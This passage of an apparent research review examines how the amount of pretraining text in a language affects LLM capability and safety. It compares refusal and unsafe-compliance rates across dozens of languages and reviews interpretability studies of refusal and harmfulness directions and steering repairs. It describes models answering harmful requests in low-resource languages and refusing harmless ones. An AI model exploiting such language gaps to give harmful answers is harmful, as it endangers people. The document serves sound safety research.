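Filtering out toxic text is a more direct problem for a safety test. The developers removed the 5% of documents that their classifiers rated most toxic, but only in English and eight other languages, including Chinese, Spanish and Polish. They did not apply this filter to Russian, Hindi or Swahili. Reading more toxic Hindi might make a model less safe in Hindi, or better at recognizing toxic requests. Russian is useful here because it has the most text after English but was not filtered for toxicity.

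Because the data is open, researchers can also count text on a particular subject. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* describes a full-text search of the training data that includes Arabic, Thai, Filipino and Kabyle, a Berber language of Algeria. With a similar index for Hausa, a researcher could count the pages about pesticides.

The amount of data each language received is harder to measure for Apertus 1.5, because the counts above cover only the first version. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* that Apertus 1.5 continued from the first models with about 4 trillion more tokens for the smaller one and 2 trillion for the larger, including images and audio as well as text. The datasets are public, so a researcher could count the tokens added in each language. Those counts could then be compared with existing safety results, since Neuwinger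 and colleagues tested both versions in up to 60 languages.

### Whether safety follows the same dose

ATLAS predicts loss, and nobody has shown that safety depends on the same effective dose. Loss is averaged over ordinary web text, so a model can lower it by learning spelling, grammar and common phrases, which don't teach it to refuse a request for poison. The ATLAS models also had no safety training, so the experiments can't test whether the effective dose predicts refusals.

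The transfer weights are the most doubtful part. English text may help a model predict Yoruba only slightly, because the two languages share few words. But if the model represents the meaning of a harmful request in much the same way in both languages, English might contribute much more to refusal than to prediction. In the invented example, suppose language A's weight is 0.01 for loss but 0.1 for refusal, while language B's is 0.001 for both. The two languages would still have the same dose for loss, but for refusal A would have 101 billion effective tokens and B only 11 billion. The weight for refusal could just as easily be lower than the weight for loss, if developers' English examples teach the model to react to particular English words.

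Researchers could find out by fitting the same formula to refusal rates and comparing the two sets of weights. They would need many models with the same safety training but different language mixtures, because within a single model each language comes with only one mixture of other languages. Apertus isn't enough, because it has only two sizes and both were trained on nearly the same mixture.

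## Whether capability or safety falls faster

Developers publish capability results for more languages than they do safety results. The two Claude system cards discussed earlier cover refusals in only seven languages. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page for software developers, gives capability scores for 15 languages, including Swahili and Yoruba. The scores come from Global-MMLU, a translation of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of subjects from school mathematics to law. Each score is a percentage of the same model's score in English.

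| Model | Best language after English | Hindi | Swahili | Yoruba (worst) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% (Spanish) | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% (Spanish, French, Arabic, Chinese) | 99.2% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0% (Spanish) | 98.5% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.1% (Spanish, Portuguese) | 96.6% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

The gap between the best and worst of these languages is 1.3 points for Fable, the top model in the range, and 11.1 points for Haiku, the bottom one. Anthropic doesn't publish its models' sizes, but this order suggests that larger models lose less in languages with less text. Fable's losses are almost too small to interpret. Its shortfall in Yoruba is 1.5 points, while Anthropic left out up to 1.7% of the questions from each score because they went unanswered or its safety classifiers blocked them.

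The curve was much steeper until recently. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Multilingual support* covers Haiku 4.5, and an even older one gives scores for Haiku 3.5.

| Language | Haiku 3.5 | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 94.6% | 96.4% | 98.1% |
| Hindi | 80.1% | 92.4% | 96.6% |
| Bengali | 72.9% | 90.4% | 95.4% |
| Swahili | 64.7% | 78.3% | 94.0% |
| Yoruba | 46.1% | 52.7% | 87.0% |

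Haiku's Bengali score came close to its English score before its Yoruba score did. Between versions 3.5 and 4.5, its Bengali score rose by 17.5 points and its Yoruba score by only 6.6. By then its Bengali score had little room left to rise, and in the next version its Yoruba score rose by 34.3 points. Haiku 3.5 reached 90% of its English score in 8 of the 14 other languages, Haiku 4.5 in 12 and Haiku 5.5 in 13. The larger models scored higher than Haiku throughout. Sonnet scored 64.9% in Yoruba in version 3.5 and 79.7% in version 4.5, and Opus 4 scored 78.9%.

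Part of the improvement may come from changes in how the models were tested. The older scores used MMLU questions that professionals had translated into 14 languages, and the newest use Global-MMLU. Haiku 3.5 also answered without extended thinking, while Haiku 4.5 used it and the latest models reasoned at their highest effort setting. A model that reasons at length can translate a Yoruba question into English before it picks an answer, and it never has to write Yoruba. Useful help in Yoruba usually requires writing the language, so practical ability probably falls faster than these scores.

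### Why the two curves need a common scale

Plotting refusal rates next to these scores wouldn't show which falls faster, because they have different floors. A model that guesses at random still gets about 25% of four-option questions right, but its refusal rate on harmful requests may fall to zero. Anthropic doesn't give Haiku 3.5's actual accuracy in English. If it was 75%, then Haiku 3.5's Yoruba score of 46.1% of its English accuracy means an accuracy of about 35%, only 10 points better than guessing. Haiku 3.5 would then have kept about 19% of its English advantage over guessing, much less than the published 46.1% suggests.

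The comparison also depends on how we measure a fall. According to Xu and colleagues, Apertus-70B scored 70.1% on MMLU in English and an average of 62.9% on Global-MMLU. On MSafeTemp, it avoided unsafe compliance with 94.7% of harmful requests in English and an average of 87.0% in translation. Accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points and the rate of safe responses by 7.7, so the two fell about equally in percentage points.

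Percentage points can be misleading near 0% or 100%, where there is little room left to move. Statisticians often use log-odds instead, which stretch out the ends of the scale:

log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

The log-odds of a correct answer fall from ln(0.701 / 0.299) = 0.85 to ln(0.629 / 0.371) = 0.53, a drop of 0.32. The log-odds of a safe response fall from ln(0.947 / 0.053) = 2.88 to ln(0.870 / 0.130) = 1.90, a drop of 0.98. On this scale, safety falls about three times as far as capability. Correcting the accuracies for guessing increases the drop in capability to only 0.39.

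Log-odds may not be the right scale either. They treat a fall from 99.7% to 99.4% as equal to a fall from 50% to 33%, because both halve the odds, but the second adds far more harmful answers. A researcher could instead compare how much text a model needs in a language to reach 90% of its English accuracy with how much it needs to reach 90% of its English refusal rate. The result wouldn't depend on whether the researcher plotted percentages or log-odds, though it would still depend on the choice of 90%.

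### How competence and refusal combine

For anyone worried about misuse, the most important number is how often a model gives a harmful answer. To do so, it must both fail to refuse and be competent enough to help:

harmful answers = competence × (1 − refusal rate)

Competence here means the chance that a response is harmful if the model doesn't refuse. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Text in the language | Competence | Refusal rate | Harmful answers |
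|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75% |
| Some | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 × 0.40 = 28% |
| Little | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 × 0.70 = 14% |

The risk is highest in the middle row, where failures to refuse are eight times as common as in the first row but competence is only about a quarter lower. From the middle row to the third, failures to refuse less than double, while competence falls by more than two-thirds.

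We can't simply use a model's score on a test such as MMLU as its competence in this formula, because the requests it fails to refuse may be the ones it understands least. Suppose a model understands 70% of harmful requests, refuses 60% of all harmful requests, and gives a harmful answer whenever it understands a request and doesn't refuse it. It then gives harmful answers to 28% of the requests if its refusals are unrelated to its understanding, but to 10% if it understands every request it refuses.

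A peak in the middle also doesn't show that capability spreads further than safety. If competence and refusal were always equal, and rose together from 0% to 100%, harmful answers would still peak at 25%, when both were at 50%. The height of the peak is more informative. If refusal lagged, so that a model with 50% competence refused only 25% of the time, the peak could be about 38%. If refusal led, and the same model refused 71% of the time, the peak might be only 15%. (These examples set the refusal rate to the square of competence and to its square root.)

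### Whether published results show a peak

Two of the studies discussed earlier may each show one side of a peak in harmful responses. In Shen and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 gave far more harmful answers in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. When it didn't refuse a low-resource request, nearly half of its responses were harmful, so it was competent enough for its weaker refusals to result in more harmful answers. Anyanwu and colleagues found the opposite pattern for requests for harmful instructions. The models refused less often in Yoruba than in English, but they also complied unsafely less often. When they didn't refuse, 56% of their responses were harmful in English and only 14% in Yoruba.

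Apertus is better suited to comparing capability and safety, because its developers published the amount of training text for many of its languages. The table groups the 59 translations in MSafeTemp by the document counts that Hernández-Cano and colleagues list, with five African languages in a separate row. Each row shows the average of the unsafe compliance rates that Neuwinger and colleagues report for its languages.

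| Languages | Documents per language | Apertus-8B | Apertus-70B | Apertus-v1.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Separate datasets | 6.8% | 5.3% | 0.3% |
| 10, including Russian and French | Over 100 million | 8.6% | 10.5% | 0.6% |
| 25, including Turkish and Hindi | 10–100 million | 10.0% | 14.5% | 1.2% |
| 19, including Latvian and Welsh | Under 10 million | 11.0% | 13.2% | 2.7% |
| Amharic, Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu | Under 10 million (Swahili: 1.2 million) | 10.0% | 10.4% | 9.5% |

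Apertus-70B's rate rises and then falls, as in the invented example, but this is weak evidence of a peak. The last row groups languages by continent, so some languages in the row above, such as Welsh, may have just as little text. On MSafeTemp's second set of requests, which covers fewer languages, the pattern looks more like a plateau with a slight dip at the end. The rate was 4.3% in English and then 14.6%, 14.1%, 15.1% and 12.1% in the same four groups.

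The rates also vary widely within each group. Apertus-8B's three highest rates are in Swahili (17.8%), Armenian (17.7%) and Korean (17.3%), although Korean has nearly 50 times as many documents as Swahili. Its two lowest are in French and Amharic (both 4.9%). The rate is probably low in French because the model refuses requests, and in Amharic because it lacks competence in the language, since it refused 23.3% of harmless requests in French and 0.3% in Amharic.

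Some of the decline in the languages with the least text comes from broken output. Neuwinger and colleagues report that Apertus-70B gets stuck in loops on most Amharic prompts in the second set. They removed the looping responses before scoring that set, so its Amharic rate is based on an unrepresentative minority of prompts. They kept looping responses in the first set, where a judge would normally count them as safe.

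The rate for Apertus-v1.5-8B doesn't decline. It is highest in the five African languages, reaching 15.5% in Yoruba, compared with 9.6% for the older model of the same size. Perhaps the new version has become competent enough in Yoruba to give harmful answers but hasn't learned to refuse in it. We don't know how many of its extra training tokens were in Yoruba, so we can't tell whether more Yoruba text caused the change.

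### Dose, capability and safety in the same model

Fully comparing how fast capability and safety fall would require the amount of text, the accuracy and the unsafe compliance rate for each language. The main Apertus results give Global-MMLU only as an average over 15 languages, so only English has its own figure for all three. Apertus-70B trained on more than 8 trillion English tokens, scores 70.1% on MMLU in English and complies with 5.3% of harmful English requests. In other languages, it trained on about 6 trillion tokens in total, and it averages 62.9% accuracy and 13.0% unsafe compliance. From these two points, we can tell that accuracy and safety are both lower outside English, but not how little text a language must have before either starts to fall sharply, or which does so first.

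Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that Apertus translates Romansh, a small language spoken in Switzerland, better than Llama-3.3-70B does, but Romansh has no safety results because MSafeTemp doesn't include it. The missing Global-MMLU accuracies would be fairly easy to fill in, because anyone can download Apertus and run the benchmark in one language at a time. MSafeTemp covers every language in Anthropic's table, so 15 languages could soon have both capability and safety results.

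Accuracies from Xu and colleagues allow a similar two-point comparison for seven of the models that Neuwinger and colleagues tested.

| Model | MMLU, English | Global-MMLU, average | Unsafe compliance, English | Unsafe compliance, translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.5% | 83.0% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 90.5% | 84.7% | 6.0% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 87.6% | 77.7% | 8.0% | 5.3% |
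| Apertus-8B | 60.6% | 55.5% | 6.8% | 10.1% |
| Apertus-70B | 70.1% | 62.9% | 5.3% | 13.0% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 70.5% | 59.4% | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 80.1% | 65.0% | 0.2% | 13.7% |

All seven models are less accurate outside English, but only four are clearly less safe. The apparent relationship between the two losses depends on one model, Olmo, which loses the most accuracy and the most safety. The correlation between the loss of accuracy and the rise in unsafe compliance is 0.56 across all seven models but −0.19 without Olmo. Llama loses almost 10 points of accuracy and becomes slightly safer.

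Model size also seems to affect capability and safety differently. Larger Claude models keep more of their accuracy in languages with little pretraining data. Apertus-70B is more accurate than Apertus-8B both in English and on average across languages, but it gives more harmful answers in translation. This is consistent with the formula, since a more competent model does more harm whenever it fails to refuse.

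The true accuracy losses may be smaller than this table shows. Hernández-Cano and colleagues, who report almost the same scores for the two older Apertus models, had models reason step by step on the English test but not on Global-MMLU. Some of the difference in scores between the two tests may therefore come from the prompts.

### How the predictions of Soares and Millidge fare

Applied to languages, Soares's argument predicts that a model will be able to help with harmful requests in a language before it reliably refuses them. Olmo fits this well. Its many harmful answers in Albanian and Bengali show that it has some competence there that its safety training doesn't control. Apertus-v1.5-8B's results in Yoruba also fit.

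Qwen3.5-27B is the best counterexample. Its highest unsafe compliance rate in any of the 59 translations is 1.2%, in Zulu. If its competence were 50% in some language between Spanish and Zulu, it would have to refuse at least 97.6% of harmful requests there to keep that rate at most 1.2%, so its refusals would have generalized much further than its competence. But Qwen might be highly competent in all 60 languages, as Fable 5.2 seems to be in the 15 that Anthropic lists, in which case its results can't show what happens when a model's competence is limited.

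If Millidge's argument is right, harmful answers will mostly be incompetent in languages with little pretraining text. Anyanwu and colleagues' Yoruba results support this, since only 14% of the responses that weren't refusals were harmful. GPT-4's 2023 results support it less well, since nearly half of such responses were harmful.

If the argument is right, a model would probably also be more cautious when it is unsure, and so refuse more harmless requests in languages with little pretraining text. The table shows how often the Apertus models refused harmless requests in the same groups of languages, again as averages of the rates from Neuwinger and colleagues.

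| Languages | Apertus-8B | Apertus-70B | Apertus-v1.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20.9% | 15.2% | 33.0% |
| 10 with over 100 million documents | 13.8% | 7.9% | 30.8% |
| 25 with 10–100 million | 11.2% | 4.9% | 26.3% |
| 19 with under 10 million | 7.1% | 4.3% | 19.3% |
| Five African languages | 1.2% | 1.4% | 5.5% |

All three models refuse fewer harmless requests at every step down in pretraining data, which is the opposite of the prediction. This trend is much more consistent than the one for unsafe compliance. If the models had only become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, they would probably refuse more of the harmless ones. Instead, they seem to refuse less of everything as text becomes scarcer. Some of the decline may also come from confused replies, which don't count as refusals.

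Three of the other five models, Qwen, GPT-OSS and Olmo, also refused fewer harmless requests in the five African languages than in English, while Llama and Gemma refused about as many in both. Claude, however, refuses slightly more harmless requests in Hindi than in English. Millidge presents caution as a fallback available to an unsure system, but a model will probably use it only if its training rewards that. These results are therefore evidence about how developers train models today, and they don't refute the claim that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about.

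Training can increase a model's caution more in some languages than in others. Xu and colleagues report that the later stages of training made Apertus 1.5 refuse many more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Between Apertus-8B and Apertus-v1.5-8B, the refusal rate on these requests rose by 12 points in English but by only about 4 in the five African languages.

Neither prediction holds for every model. Refusal falls faster than competence in Olmo and probably in Apertus, while competence may fall faster in Qwen. All three were trained on far more English than Yoruba, so the difference between them probably comes from how their developers trained them as well as from the amount of text.

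The question is more urgent now that capability falls less in languages with little pretraining data. In the invented example, a model with a competence of 0.20 and a refusal rate of 0.30 gave harmful answers 14% of the time. If its competence rose to 0.95 and its refusal rate stayed the same, it would give them 66.5% of the time. Claude has improved so much in Yoruba that incompetence no longer prevents many harmful answers, and the two system cards don't report how often it refuses harmful requests in that language.

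### Whether refusal is a fair stand-in for alignment

Soares and Millidge disagree about whether an AI system will pursue what its makers want, and refusing harmful requests is only a small part of doing so. GPT-OSS-20B is one of the safest models in MSafeTemp, but it refuses about a third of harmless requests, which its makers presumably don't want. A model could also learn to refuse by recognizing certain words, without acquiring a broader aim that would guide it in situations its training didn't cover.

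A model can become much better at recognizing harmful content without behaving much more as its developers intend. Xu and colleagues measured how well the 8B version of Apertus 1.5 recognized subtly toxic text and how closely it followed its developers' published charter of values at successive stages of training. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers raised the recognition score from 53.8% to 73.3% but the charter score only from 33.4% to 34.3%. The next stage, in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse responses, raised the recognition score to 81.9% and the charter score to 56.8%.

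Other measures may also vary differently with the amount of text. The study of trolley problems in 107 languages found no strong evidence that models agreed less with people in languages with less text, although refusal rates often fall sharply there. A test of charter alignment in Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba would show whether broader values change along with refusal rates or separately.

Comparisons between refusal and competence also favour refusal, because refusing takes little language skill. A model can decline a request in Yoruba with one short memorized sentence, but it may need several accurate paragraphs to help someone make a poison. Refusal might therefore persist in a language with little pretraining data only because it is easier to write. A fairer comparison would use a safe response that is as hard to write as the harmful one, such as talking a user out of poisoning a neighbour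 or explaining what to do after an accidental poisoning.

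## What carries safety training from one language to another

After InstructGPT followed instructions in French in 2022, some people guessed that tuning had mostly changed parts of the network that handle meaning in any language. Researchers can now test that guess by examining a model's internal activity. If the guess is right, English safety training should also teach a model to refuse a request for poison in Yoruba, provided that the model represents the request similarly in both languages. Pretraining data would then affect safety by determining how closely the two representations match.

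### Where languages meet inside a model

A language model processes text in a series of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer represents a token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, which the next layer revises. If an English request and its translation have similar activations at some layer, the later layers will process them similarly.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LASA*, looked for the layers where this happens. They gave seven models the same requests in several languages and measured whether the activations grouped more by language or by meaning. Their measure, the silhouette score, compares a request's average distance from the rest of its own group (a) with its average distance from the nearest other group (b):

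silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means overlapping ones. The activations clustered by language in the early layers, by meaning in the middle layers, and by language again in the late layers, where the model prepares its answer. Meaning most outweighed language at a layer between 44% and 68% of the way through each model. In the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B, harmful requests in English and Swahili formed one group and harmless requests in the two languages formed another.

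English safety training could carry over to Swahili through the model's middle layers. If it teaches the model to refuse whenever those layers represent a request for poison, the model will also refuse a Swahili request that produces the same representation. This can fail if the model is too weak in Swahili to represent the request properly, or if training has tied refusal to English wording instead of to meaning.

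### Reducing toxicity with English training alone

Li, Yong and Bach (2024) found strong evidence of this kind of transfer for a simpler behaviour than refusal in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*. They used DPO to train six models to avoid toxic language, with 24,576 English prompts that each had a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. They then had the models continue toxic passages in 17 languages, 25 times per passage. For mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, the chance that at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9% on average. For Llama 3 8B it fell from 64.2% to 20.1%, although Meta had pretrained that model mostly on English.

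Li and colleagues also looked for the cause in mGPT's neurons and identified 36, out of 196,608, that contributed to toxic text in English. Each neuron responds to a pattern in the activations by making certain words more likely, and some of the 36 did this for words on the same theme in several languages. Turning down all 36 lowered the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. The English training had also made these neurons less active in every language, which explains how it could affect languages it didn't include.

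Toxicity fell more in languages that mGPT represented more like English. Li and colleagues measured this similarity by using the model's activations to match sentences in each language with their English translations. Matching accuracy correlated with the reduction in toxicity at 0.73, though with so few languages the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.9. Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, the four languages with the fewest tokens in mGPT's pretraining data.

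That pattern fits the data-abundance view, but similarity to English could also explain it. Toxicity fell most in Romance and Germanic languages, which share an alphabet and many words with English. Czech is also an Indo-European language written in the Latin alphabet, yet it was among the languages that improved least, which helps a little to separate the explanations.

A model can become less toxic by avoiding certain words, but to refuse a request it must recognize the harm and give a different kind of answer. Refusal may therefore transfer between languages less easily than reduced toxicity does. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, tuning on English alone halved the rate of harmful responses in English but didn't lower the average rate in low-resource languages. Li and colleagues tested no low-resource languages because their toxicity-scoring tool didn't cover them.

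### Recognizing harm without refusing

When a model answers a harmful request in Amharic, it may have failed to detect the harm, or detected it and answered anyway. Aziz and colleagues tried to distinguish these failures in the three models and 23 languages where they had measured refusals. From the high tier to the low tier, refusals of harmful requests fell by half, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from about 1% to 10%.

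The averages hide large differences. Llama-3.1-8B refused only 57.0% of harmful requests in Japanese and 50.5% in Korean. Neuwinger and colleagues found the larger Llama-3.3-70B less safe in these two languages, among others, than in English. In Yoruba, the three models refused an average of 43.6% of harmful requests, almost exactly the average for Yoruba's tier. But Qwen2.5-7B refused 43.5% of harmful Yoruba requests and 39.8% of harmless ones, so it barely distinguished between them.

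To look for recognition inside the models, Aziz and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction. They recorded the activations at the last token of each request, at one layer, and averaged them separately for harmful and harmless requests. The direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to a length of 1:

v = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

The harmfulness score of a new request x measures how far its activations, h(x), lie along that direction:

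s(x) = h(x) · v

Suppose a model had only two activations. If they averaged (4, 4.5) for harmful requests and (1, 0.5) for harmless ones, the difference would be (3, 4), which has a length of 5, so v would be (0.6, 0.8). The average harmful request would score 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 4.5 = 6, and the average harmless one would score 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.

Aziz and colleagues computed the direction from the ten high-resource languages combined and used it to score requests in the other 13. They calculated how often a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, which would happen half the time by chance. It happened more than 85% of the time in most languages and far more often than chance in all of them, including languages where the model usually failed to refuse.

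The scores were lower in low-resource languages. In the invented example, suppose the model refuses any request that scores above 4. In English, harmful requests average 6 and harmless ones 1, while in Yoruba they average 3 and 0. If scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the model refuses about 98% of harmful requests in English and 16% in Yoruba. But a harmful Yoruba request scores higher than a harmless one 98% of the time. With a threshold of 1.5 for Yoruba, the model would refuse 93% of harmful requests and 7% of harmless ones.

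Aziz and colleagues found evidence that the score affects refusal, though real models don't apply a single explicit threshold. When they added a multiple of the harmfulness direction to the activations, the models refused harmful requests more often. Low-resource languages needed a larger multiple than high-resource ones, which is consistent with their lower scores.

This result supports part of Millidge's argument, since the ability to judge whether a request is harmful seems to spread further across languages than the ability to refuse it. It also shows a limit of that argument, because these models often answered requests that their activations represented as harmful.

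The direction may partly measure topic and style rather than harm, because the harmful requests came from safety benchmarks and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. Aziz and colleagues also tested their classifiers on harmful requests from two other benchmarks. The classifiers still separated these well from harmless requests, but the harmless requests again came from Alpaca. A stricter test would use pairs of harmful and harmless requests with nearly the same wording, such as those in MSafeTemp.

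### Recalibrating with 32 examples

If harmful requests are recognizable but score too low, a few examples in each language might be enough to adjust for the difference. Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier on activations from the high-resource languages, then calibrated it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests in the target language. When the classifier labels a request as harmful, their method adds the harmfulness direction to the activations before the model answers, without changing the model's weights.

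The measure of success was selectivity, the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones. The table shows average selectivity across the six low-resource languages.

| Model | Unmodified | High-resource examples only | With 32 examples of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

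Across all three models, refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose by only about 3 points, to 12.7%. Scores on Global-MMLU barely changed. Qwen and Gemma gained most of the benefit without examples in the target language, but Llama became less selective unless it had them. For Gemma, examples from one low-resource language worked almost as well in the other five as in that language, so a developer might not need examples in all of them.

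The gains suggest that the models had some usable information about harm in these languages, but they don't show that better calibration would fix every failure. The classifier had mislabelled as harmless 94% of the harmful requests that Gemma still didn't refuse. For Qwen, it had correctly labelled 68% of the remaining failures as harmful, but adding the direction hadn't produced a refusal. In Amharic, the classifier flagged 83.6% of harmful requests, yet Qwen refused only 32.2%. Qwen may know too little Amharic to write a refusal, or its refusals may depend on something that this direction doesn't capture.

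The paper's title therefore overstates its evidence by calling these "Action Failures, Not Representation Failures". The abstract more carefully claims that a complete absence of information about harm can't explain many of the failures.

### A much weaker signal in four African languages

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They translated Do-Not-Answer, a set of English requests that a model should decline, into Twi (a language of Ghana), Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected the translations and wrote versions that suited local culture.

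They computed the English refusal direction in almost the same way as Aziz and colleagues, as the average activation for harmful requests minus the average for harmless text, but without scaling it to a length of 1. They then computed the same difference in each African language and measured how much of the English difference it retained:

retained signal = (r_English · r_language) / (r_English · r_English) × 100%

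A language would score 100% if its harmful and harmless text differed exactly as they do in English. A score of zero means the difference has no component along the English direction, and a negative score means harmful text lies slightly on the harmless side. The table shows results for literal translations at layer 16.

| Language | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
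| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |

Only Swahili in Llama is above 10%, and native speakers also found that Llama refused harmful requests better in Swahili than in the other three languages. The culturally adapted requests gave similar results, so unfamiliar local references can't be the main reason for the weak signal.

Oppong and colleagues conclude that English safety training doesn't reliably carry over to these languages. They also think that models sometimes understand a request without connecting it to refusal, and Aziz and colleagues hold a similar view. The two groups disagree about whether the English signal of harm is present in these languages, where a repair could build on it.

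They also estimated the chance that a model would begin with a standard refusal phrase in English or the language of the request, which averaged about 1%. This method probably misses many refusals worded differently. Its average estimate across the models for Swahili is about 0.2%, whereas Aziz and colleagues counted refusals in 38.6% of Llama's responses to harmful Swahili requests.

### Whether refusal directions are universal

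The idea that one refusal direction might work in every language comes from Wang and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that these directions transfer almost perfectly between languages in which a model is already safe. Only one of the 14 languages they tested, Yoruba, was clearly low-resource, and the transfer was limited there. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated their method on Qwen2.5-14B with three more languages. Belarusian is closely related to Russian, Tajik is a form of Persian written in Cyrillic, and Bashkir is a Turkic language spoken in Russia.

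The table includes each language's class in the ranking by Joshi and colleagues, where 5 means the most resources. Separation is the silhouette score for harmful and harmless requests.

| Language | Resource class | Harmful requests refused | Separation | Refused after adding the English direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 95.1% | 0.356 | Not applicable |
| Belarusian | 3 | 75.3% | 0.169 | 99% |
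| Yoruba | 2 | 38.5% | 0.085 | Not tested |
| Bashkir | 1 | 12.1% | 0.046 | 59% |
| Tajik | 1 | 8.0% | 0.065 | 57% |

Ivanova concludes that universality is a matter of degree. Adding the English direction almost eliminated harmful compliance in Belarusian, where the model already refused fairly often, but reduced it only partly in Bashkir and Tajik. Refusals in those two languages still rose by nearly 50 points, which suggests that the English direction has something to do with refusal there. Some of the increase may come from the model refusing more requests of every kind, which these figures can't rule out because they cover only harmful requests.

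The choice of layer also affects how similar the direction looks across languages. At layer 30, where Ivanova computed the English direction, the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to it. Bashkir matched English better around layers 35 to 40, and Tajik matched English best around layers 20 to 25. Comparing languages at a single layer could therefore miss a similarity that appears earlier or later in the network.

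### Why the researchers disagree

The choice of languages and models can't explain the main disagreement. Aziz et al. and Oppong et al. both tested Swahili and Amharic in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and they reached different conclusions about the same combinations of language and model.

Part of the explanation is that they measured different things. Aziz and colleagues measured how often harmful requests score higher than harmless ones, which depends on the size of the gap relative to the spread of scores. Oppong and colleagues compared the size of the gap with the gap in English. In the invented example, the Yoruba gap of 3 is 60% of the English gap of 5. If the Yoruba averages were instead 0.3 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.1, harmful requests would still score higher 98% of the time, but the gap would be only 6% of the English one.

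Different definitions can't explain the negative values, however. If harmful Swahili requests usually score higher than harmless ones along a direction, the difference between their averages should normally be positive. Aziz and colleagues computed the direction from several high-resource languages and looked at slightly different layers, but the harmless text is a more likely cause of the negative values.

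Aziz and colleagues translated the same harmless English requests into every language. Oppong and colleagues took their harmless text from unrelated sources, such as a translation corpus for Twi and a collection of safety prompts for English, so their comparison between languages also reflects any difference in the topic or form of that text. In the invented example, if the harmless Yoruba text averaged 3.2 instead of 0, the retained signal would fall from 60% to −4%, even though the model would represent harmful requests exactly as before.

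Their harmful requests were also milder on average. Do-Not-Answer includes questions such as whether the model can prescribe antidepressants, while the benchmarks that Aziz and colleagues used consist mostly of openly malicious requests. A model may represent these two kinds of request differently even in English.

*Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (Faruna, 2026) used another definition, based on the angle between a model's average activations for harmful requests in English and in another language. Without a comparison to harmless requests, this measure also reflects differences between the languages that are unrelated to harmfulness. It doesn't predict refusal well. In Llama-3-8B, Arabic was almost as far from English as Yoruba (0.90 and 0.95, where 0 means the same direction), yet the model refused 90% of harmful requests in Arabic and 14% in Yoruba.

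| Researchers | What they measured | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Aziz and colleagues | How often harmful requests outscore harmless ones | Differences in topic or style between harmful and harmless requests |
| Oppong and colleagues | The size of the gap between harmful and harmless text, relative to English | Harmless text that differs between languages |
| Ivanova | How distinctly harmful and harmless requests form groups | Variation in the activations that has nothing to do with harm |
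| Faruna | The angle between harmful requests in English and another language | Anything else that distinguishes the two languages |

The refusal rates that these measures are meant to explain can also depend on which requests are used and how refusals are counted. Aziz and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B refused 82.5% of harmful requests in Arabic, while Faruna found that it refused 11%.

The evidence favours Aziz and colleagues' narrower claim that models have some usable information about harm in these languages, because they used matched translations and showed that the information could improve refusals. Oppong and colleagues are right that a direction computed in English can be unreliable in other languages. Both groups tested models with fewer than ten billion parameters, so their results may not hold for the largest current models. Running Oppong and colleagues' calculation on the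 matched translations would show how much of the disagreement comes from the harmless text.

### Repairing refusal through shared representations

Faruna tried a repair that needs no examples in the target language. The method computes a direction from English requests and adds enough of it to bring each request's score up to a fixed minimum. In Llama-3.1-70B, this raised refusals of harmful requests by 96 to 100 percentage points in Yoruba, Igala, Igbo and Hausa. One reader judged 92% of a sample of the Yoruba refusals to be genuine.

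But Faruna didn't measure how often the repaired 70-billion-parameter model refused harmless requests. Llama-3-8B refused nearly all harmless requests after Faruna applied the same method to it. In the smaller models, most of the apparent refusals expressed confusion about the language. The method also reduced refusals in Arabic in Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-7B. Arabic has far more text than Yoruba, so the amount of text doesn't reliably predict where an English direction will help.

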